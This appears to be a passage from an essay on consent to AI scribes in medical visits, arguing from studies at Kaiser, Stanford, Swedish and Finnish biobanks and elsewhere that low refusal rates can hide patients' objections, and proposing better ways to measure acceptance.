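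Clinics have decent reasons not to give patients recordings. They would have to keep the recordings longer, and each copy could reach someone the patient doesn't want to hear it, such as an abusive partner who reads her messages. But without the audio, she can't check whether the software misheard her or find out exactly what she would be asking a company to delete. If a clinic won't share recordings with patients, it should tell them when it asks for consent, since some would agree only if they could have a copy.

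## What a refusal rate shows

Very few patients refuse a scribe, so clinics seldom hear from those who would agree only on certain terms. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, fewer than 0.5% refused, according to a 2025 paper by Aaron Tierney and colleagues that Lawrence and colleagues cite. Doctors there had used the scribe at more than 2.5 million visits. Whether the low refusal rate means that over 99.5% of patients consented depends on whom the staff asked and how they counted the answers.

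### Who could have refused at Kaiser

Lawrence and colleagues give the figure for settings with standard notification procedures, "such as signage or verbal explanation". A doctor who explains the scribe and pauses gives the patient a chance to say no, but some patients will walk past a sign without reading it, and those who read it aren't asked for an answer.

Kaiser's staff seem to have asked patients for consent as well as putting up signs, at least some of the time. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* reports that in the 2023 pilot, clinics had a one-page handout and posters, and obtained patients' consent before using the scribe. In AMA's *AI scribes for clinicians*, Brian Hoberman, who leads technology for Kaiser's physicians, gives the request as "Is it OK with you if we use this tool?" But Kaiser Permanente's own summary of the research says only that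 patients "are informed" that the scribe is in use.

If nearly every doctor asked Hoberman's question, fewer than one patient in 200 refused a direct request. If many doctors relied on signs instead, the figure includes people who didn't know there was anything to refuse. Neither Kaiser's summary nor Lawrence and colleagues report which was more common, or how staff recorded a refusal.

It is also unclear what the 0.5% is a percentage of. Lawrence and colleagues write of 2.5 million "users", but Kaiser's summary lists 2,576,627 visits, and many patients must have come more than once. If the rate is per visit, it amounts to at most about 12,900 refusals. A patient who dislikes the scribe and comes six times could account for six of them, or only one if her doctor stopped asking after the first. The 2.5 million are visits at which a doctor used the scribe, so any refusals must have been counted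 separately.

### From refusals to objections

A patient refuses only if she knows she has a choice, objects to the scribe, and says so. The refusal rate is therefore the product of three shares:

refusal rate = share aware of a choice × share of those who object × share of objectors who speak up

The estimated share of patients who object is the refusal rate divided by the share who know they can refuse, then by the share of objectors who speak up when they know they can. If 95% of patients know they can refuse and 90% of the objectors among them speak up, a refusal rate of 0.5% means that about 0.6% object (0.5% ÷ 0.95 ÷ 0.90). If those shares are 30% and 10%, the same refusal rate means that about 17% object.

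| Share of patients who object, if 0.5% refuse | 90% of objectors speak up | 50% speak up | 10% speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% aware of a choice | 0.6% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 60% aware | 0.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 30% aware | 1.9% | 3.3% | 17% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements from Kaiser. The 30% is plausible because it matches the share of respondents in the Dutch trial who knew about tissue storage under plain opt-out, but Kaiser's share was probably higher if its doctors asked aloud.

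The share of objectors who speak up is harder to estimate. The experiments in which people handed over their phones don't provide it, because nobody knows how many participants wanted to refuse. The Philippine hiring experiment is more useful. It suggested that only about a quarter of the applicants who would have preferred a human interviewer ended the AI interview. If a quarter of Kaiser's objectors spoke up and nearly all patients knew they could, about 2% of patients objected. But patients might be more likely to speak up than applicants, because declining a scribe has smaller consequences than leaving a job interview, or less likely, because saying no to one's own doctor may be more awkward than ending a call with a machine.

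The formula assumes that people who are unaware of the choice would object as often as those who know about it. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People who worry about privacy may be more likely to read the notice, in which case unaware people would object less often. But immigrant patients refused more often at Radboud, and they may also be the most likely to miss a notice in Dutch.

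The share of people who object also depends on what they have heard. In the NYU survey, agreement fell from 81.6% to 55.3% once patients learned about data storage and the companies involved. A low refusal rate after a brief explanation is therefore at best evidence that patients accept what the explanation described.

### What patients say afterwards

Kaiser also surveyed patients after visits that involved a scribe. Of the 118 who replied, two-thirds were comfortable with it, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort. None of these patients had stopped the scribe, and the share who felt uneasy was still at least 16 times the refusal rate. But 8% is only about nine people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. A patient can also be slightly uneasy and still prefer that her doctor use the tool.

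*Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, a larger survey at Stanford with a more direct question, reports that 416 of 2,202 respondents (18.9%) would not like the clinician to use the scribe at another visit. Another 73.6% would like it, and the rest didn't answer. Stanford requires clinicians to notify patients before switching the scribe on, and patients may decline. All 416 had been through a visit with the scribe running, so a count of refusals would not have included them.

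Some of the 416 may have objected only after they saw the scribe at work, so they had no reason to refuse beforehand. The researchers also don't know how many patients received the survey. People who dislike something may be more likely to reply, though the researchers suspect that people who like technology were. Either way, the 18.9% isn't an estimate of the share of Stanford patients who wanted to refuse and didn't, but it would be surprising if that share were close to the 0.5% reported from Kaiser.

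One could instead argue that patients' choices are better evidence than their survey answers. Answering a questionnaire commits people to nothing, so they may express worries that hardly trouble them in practice, whereas refusing a scribe takes some conviction. Researchers in Sweden made this argument about biobanks, with far more data.

### Sweden's 1 in 690

Johnsson, Hansson and colleagues (2008), in *Patients’ refusal to consent to storage and use of samples*, collected register data from 20 of Sweden's 21 counties on samples that health services took from patients in 2005 and 2006, about 1.4 million a year. The rules required staff to obtain either consent or a refusal for each possible use of each sample. By default, researchers could not use a sample without consent.

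Patients refused storage or use in about 1 in 690 cases (0.14%). They then had to confirm the refusal on a form, and about 1 in 1,600 of all patients did. A quarter of those who confirmed wanted to restrict what happened to the sample rather than have it destroyed. Among patients who had consented, about 1 in 19,000 later withdrew.

Johnsson and colleagues concluded that presumed consent, with readily available information and a simple way to opt out, would match "people's attitudes, as expressed in their actions". They argued that Sweden was running a complex and costly administration to protect a very small minority, and possibly still failing to inform people of their rights. Researchers did lose more samples to administrative problems than to refusals. System errors accounted for 0.26% and patients' inability to consent for 0.25%.

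The study is good evidence that most Swedes accepted the storage of their samples. Even if only 30% of patients knew they had a choice and only 10% of objectors spoke up, a refusal rate of 0.14% would mean about 5% objected. Johnsson and colleagues also reason that people who deeply distrust health care would not hand over samples if they had a choice.

It is weaker evidence about which consent system Swedes wanted. In a reply published the same day, *Evidence of support for biobanking practices*, Laurie (2008), a professor of medical jurisprudence, argued that a lack of dissent where people must opt in doesn't necessarily support a move to opt-out. Laurie separates support for biobanking from support for a particular way of regulating it. For example, nearly every patient might agree when a doctor asks whether a student may watch the examination, but many of them would still resent finding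 a student in the room unannounced, because they want to be asked.

Moving to opt-out would also change what a low refusal rate means. Under the Swedish rules, staff were supposed to get an answer from each patient. If staff stopped asking, refusals would probably stay rare, partly because fewer patients would know they could refuse.

We don't know how thoroughly staff asked for consent in 2005 and 2006, which weakens both sides' arguments. Johnsson and colleagues concede that many people are unfamiliar with biobanks and may not know their rights. If busy nurses often ticked "consent" on the referral with little discussion, the nominally opt-in system was close to opt-out in practice. Refusals also varied between places. One pathology laboratory recorded a preliminary refusal rate of about 0.4%, nearly three times the national rate, but only a tenth of those patients confirmed their refusal.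 Patients in that area may have been more suspicious, but a different form or way of asking is at least as likely an explanation.

The comparison with Radboud also suggests that how people are asked matters a lot. When that Dutch hospital asked every new patient at the desk or on the portal, 7.9% refused, more than 50 times the Swedish rate. Radboud asked about medical records as well as samples, and the two countries may differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

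### Newspaper notices in Finland

Finland has gone further than Sweden in treating a lack of refusals as willingness. Under its 2013 Biobank Act, a biobank can take over old research and hospital collections after notifying the public, and a newspaper advertisement is enough. Donors can then opt out. Snell and Tarkkala report in *Questioning the rhetoric of a ‘willing population’ in Finnish biobanking* (2019) that hardly anyone has opted out, although officials expected the transfers to make more than two million Finns participants.

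Most of those people probably never knew. In a survey that Snell and Tarkkala cite, only 40% of Finns had heard of biobanks, and 63% of that group were judged to know too little to make an informed decision. That leaves about 15% of Finns who knew enough to decide, and only some of them will have seen the advertisement.

New samples require written consent, and the results there looked quite different. Biobanks told Snell and Tarkkala that people returned only 20% to 50% of the consent forms they received by post, though very few of the returned forms were refusals. A website promoting Finnish research advertised that over 90% of Finns agree to donate samples "upon request".

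Both figures could describe the same biobank. Suppose it mails 1,000 forms and gets back 285 yeses and 15 noes. Of those who replied, 95% agreed and 5% refused. Of everyone who was sent a form, 28.5% agreed, 1.5% refused and 70% gave no answer. A promoter can quote the 95% and a critic the 28.5%, but neither knows what the other 700 people think. The survey is a clue to their views, since 44% of respondents were interested in giving samples and 45% were uncertain.

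According to Snell and Tarkkala, Finnish officials and biobank promoters first used the idea of a willing population to advertise the country to international researchers. When consent forms came back slowly, they used the same idea to argue that formal consent was unnecessary because most Finns supported biobanks. Snell and Tarkkala reply that people can't be willing participants in something they have never heard of.

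The evidence also suggests a less drastic remedy than dropping consent, which is to ask patients in person. Some biobanks sent staff round hospital clinics to do this, and it worked better. Helsinki Biobank reached its targets that way. Biobanks considered the method slow and expensive, but those objections don't concern what patients want.

### England before and after the publicity

In England, refusals rose after awareness of an opt-out suddenly increased. Patients can register a national opt-out that stops the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. In early 2021, under 3% had done so. That summer, the government's plan to copy GP records into a central database attracted heavy press coverage, and more than a million people opted out within about a month. The share rose to about 5%, and the government postponed the plan.

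Few of those million people can have formed their views on privacy in a single month. Many must have objected earlier but not known about the opt-out, or had no reason to look for it. The earlier rate of under 3% therefore understated objection, and the later 5% probably did too, since many people will have missed the news or put off the paperwork.

However, some of the rise may reflect new objections. The coverage was about one plan and much of it was critical, so people who had been content with the old arrangements may have disliked the new one. Publicity can raise all three shares in the formula at once, so the formula can't separate these effects. A scribe vendor that got similar coverage for training its models on recordings would probably see refusals rise for the same mixture of reasons.

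### When a no is uninformed

Silence can hide objections, but people who don't object may also refuse. In *When "no" might not quite mean "no"*, Williams, Irvine and colleagues (2007) followed up people in Dundee, Scotland, who had declined to take part in research. The researchers had invited 887 people aged 65 to 84 to an interview at home about their physical and social activities. More than half had refused, most by returning a postcard. The researchers then obtained permission to send 417 of those who refused a short questionnaire about their reasons, and 256 replied.

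The most common reason was a misunderstanding. Of the 256, 55.5% thought they did too little activity to be useful, but the study was about why older people are inactive, so it particularly needed the least active. About a third thought the purpose was to get people to take up activities. One respondent was content with things as they were and thanked the researchers for their "care and kindness". Only 27.4% agreed that they were not interested in research.

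Many of the refusals were well informed, though. People could tick several reasons, and 44.9% did not want a research nurse in their home, while 39.4% did not want questions about their personal details. These are good reasons to decline a home interview, whatever one thinks of research. Williams and colleagues also warn that people may have given polite reasons instead of their real ones, particularly because the questionnaire came from their own GP. For example, saying "I'm not active enough to be useful" could be a polite way to decline.

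A recent German study found refusals that involved even less thought. In *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, Richter, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked 390 patients at a rheumatology clinic in Düsseldorf to sign a consent form for research use of their health records, including analysis by AI. A team member explained the project to patients face to face, and 292 (74.9%) signed. Richter and colleagues report that the form's content couldn't explain the refusals, because none of those who declined at the clinic had looked at it. The recorded reasons for not signing were lack of time, a general lack of interest in research, and taking the form home and never returning it.

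Some of the 98 who didn't sign were not refusing. Six people handed the form back unsigned, and two of these had ticked yes to every item, so they had presumably forgotten to sign. Others may have meant to post theirs. But a patient who hears a spoken explanation and declines to read further may be objecting to what she heard, so not reading the form doesn't prove that she had no view.

The patients who signed may have been no more careful than those who refused. Fewer than 1% asked a question about the content or a technical question, and 78.4% of those who signed agreed to all eight items. Richter and colleagues assumed in their statistical analysis that some patients would agree to everything without reading it in detail. If a refusal is uninformative because the patient didn't read the form, agreement to an unread form must be less informative too.

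A clinic should nevertheless treat an uninformed no differently from an uninformed yes. Someone who refuses gives up none of her rights, so a doctor who respects the refusal does not wrong her, even if she misunderstood the question. But a mistaken yes lets the doctor do something the patient would have forbidden. The clinic should therefore correct misunderstandings in the explanation it gives before asking. The invitation to the older people in Dundee, for example, might have said plainly that the researchers wanted to hear from people who did very little.

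Because some people refuse by mistake, the share who object can also be lower than the refusal rate. This matters for postal surveys and long forms, where a quarter or a half of people may decline, but very little for a scribe with a refusal rate of 0.5%. Even if every refusal of the scribe were a mistake, the rate would overstate objection by only half a percentage point.

### Refusals that staff never record

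A refusal rate can be calculated only if someone records the refusals. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial at a medical group in Hawaii, where 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes with an AI scribe. Clinicians had to get each patient's verbal consent and document it in the visit note, but the study did not record refusals.

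Someone who later reviewed the notes made with the scribe would find a record of consent in every one that followed the rule and no record of a refusal, because these notes exist only if the patient agreed or the doctor went ahead regardless. Patients who refused have ordinary typed notes, which look just like those of patients whose doctor didn't use the scribe that day.

*Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes another pilot with a large gap in its records. Advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners, used the scribe in 5,403 of 8,100 visits, and neither the institution nor the vendor recorded why they didn't use it in the other 2,697. Individual clinicians' use ranged from 30% of visits to 89%. Most of the 2,697 were probably the clinicians' own choice, for example because a visit was short, but an unknown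 number could have been patient refusals.

Some doctors also avoid asking the patients they think are most likely to refuse. Some of the NYU clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that they used a "gut feeling" to identify "the patients who won't like it". In Huang and colleagues' Toronto interviews, one physician said that at very sensitive appointments with a patient who was new to the scribe, "I usually just don't bring it up". This is considerate, and nobody needs to consent when the scribe stays off, but it leaves likely refusals out of the count.

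Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, eight of whom would refuse an AI scribe. She correctly guesses six of the eight and doesn't mention the scribe to them. She asks the other 94, and two refuse. Her refusal rate is 2.1%, although 8% of her patients would have refused.

Some patients also agree and then change their minds. The same Toronto physician described a patient who consented at first but later asked to have the scribe turned off, and another physician described a man who didn't want a very sensitive matter recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. Unless a clinic has a separate category for these patients, it will probably count them as having agreed.

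Other doctors don't ask. Blease and colleagues found that only 89 of the 141 British GPs in their survey who used a scribe (63%) routinely sought consent. Of those 89, 79 estimated that no more than 10% of their patients declined. One GP who didn't ask compared the scribe to a Dictaphone, which she had also used without seeking consent. Another described notices throughout the practice, including on the consulting room doors and desks. Patients who aren't asked can still object if they raise the subject themselves, but the estimates from GPs who do ask don't cover them.

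The records may also contain agreements that never happened. A lawsuit accuses Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, of recording visits without consent. The complaint alleges that medical notes said patients had agreed to be recorded when nobody had asked them. Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) overstates the evidence when it describes the case as revealing widespread consent failures, because a complaint contains only one side's claims.

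This could easily happen without anyone meaning to lie. Doctors use standard sentences to save typing, and if a template adds "patient consented to AI scribe" to every note the software drafts, the sentence shows only that the scribe was on. The wording in CTRC's guide is safer because the clinician has to choose between "consented" and "declined". But she may make that choice at the end of the day, when she is signing twenty notes and can't remember what each patient said.

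### What to measure instead

To learn whether patients accept the scribe, a clinic should start by counting all of them. For each visit, staff could record whether the doctor offered the scribe, whether the patient accepted or refused, and whether anyone switched it off partway.

The same visits can produce different refusal rates, depending on which visits and refusals the clinic counts. Suppose that out of 1,000 visits, doctors offer the AI scribe at 670, ten patients refuse it, and another 15 ask to stop it later. The refusal rate is 1.0% of all visits, 1.5% of visits where doctors offered the scribe, or 3.7% of those visits if withdrawals count too. All three are correct, but a clinic that publishes one should say which it used.

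A clinic can find the awareness rate only by asking patients. Three questions would be enough: whether a computer program recorded the visit, whether the patient could have said no, and who keeps the recording. Asking on the same day would be best, since the Dutch questionnaires arrived six weeks later and some people had probably forgotten. A random sample of 400 patients would give the awareness rate to within about five percentage points if nearly all of them answered. A tablet at the exit is likely to reach more of them than an email, though it leaves out telehealth patients.

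The clinic should also ask patients privately whether they would rather the doctor hadn't used the scribe that day. Stanford's question about future visits is similar, but its answers don't distinguish patients who wanted to refuse from those who found the tool disappointing. Someone other than the doctor should collect the responses, and patients should know that the doctor won't see their answers.

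The share of objectors who speak up is the hardest to measure, but a clinic could estimate it by giving all patients the same explanation and randomly choosing half to answer the doctor in person and half to answer on a form before the visit. If 6% refuse on the form and 1% refuse in person, about one in six objectors is speaking up to the doctor. This assumes that the form doesn't add refusals from people who tick no without thinking, as some may have done with the Dundee postcards. The clinic could check that by asking those who refused a short follow-up question.

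Most small practices can't do all this and don't need to. A health system with thousands of clinicians, or a vendor with hundreds of client hospitals, could run the experiment once and publish the result. A family doctor could just keep an accurate log and occasionally ask patients a few questions.

A low refusal rate is a poor target, because staff who know their managers like low numbers can easily get them by asking quickly, mentioning refusal last, or not asking the patients who look doubtful. An awareness target is harder to reach that way, because patients have to know about the choice before they can report it. Staff could still coach patients just before the survey, so the clinic would have to pick the sample without telling staff.

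### When a low rate does show acceptance

Low refusal rates are still good evidence when staff have asked each person directly, most people can say afterwards what they agreed to, refusing is easy, and someone counts the refusals. They are stronger evidence when a separate source agrees. The Dutch tissue trial meets most of these conditions for the 434 patients who received active information, and its questionnaire also found that nearly everyone approved of the research. In that group, 71% knew about the storage and one person refused. If only one in ten objectors sent back the form, that single refusal would mean that about 3% objected.

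Another sign that people are able to refuse is that refusals rise when there is more to object to. In the Swedish registers, confirmed refusals were far more common for semen samples than for other kinds, at 2.6% in 2005 and about 2% in 2006. Only eight men refused in each year, but the pattern suggests that people who minded could use the form. A clinic could look for the same pattern with its scribe. If patients refuse as rarely in psychiatry and sexual health as they do for a sprained ankle, either they trust the clinic deeply or the question isn't reaching them. The NYU patients' expectations about censoring themselves make the second more likely.

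On these tests, Kaiser's figure suggests that most of its patients probably accepted having software write the note, since two-thirds of those surveyed were comfortable with it and few objected even though many doctors apparently asked. We don't know how many would have refused on a private form or after hearing where the recording goes. If Kaiser improved its explanation and refusals rose from 0.5% to 5%, its consent process would probably have improved, because thousands of patients who had gone along with the scribe would now be turning it down.
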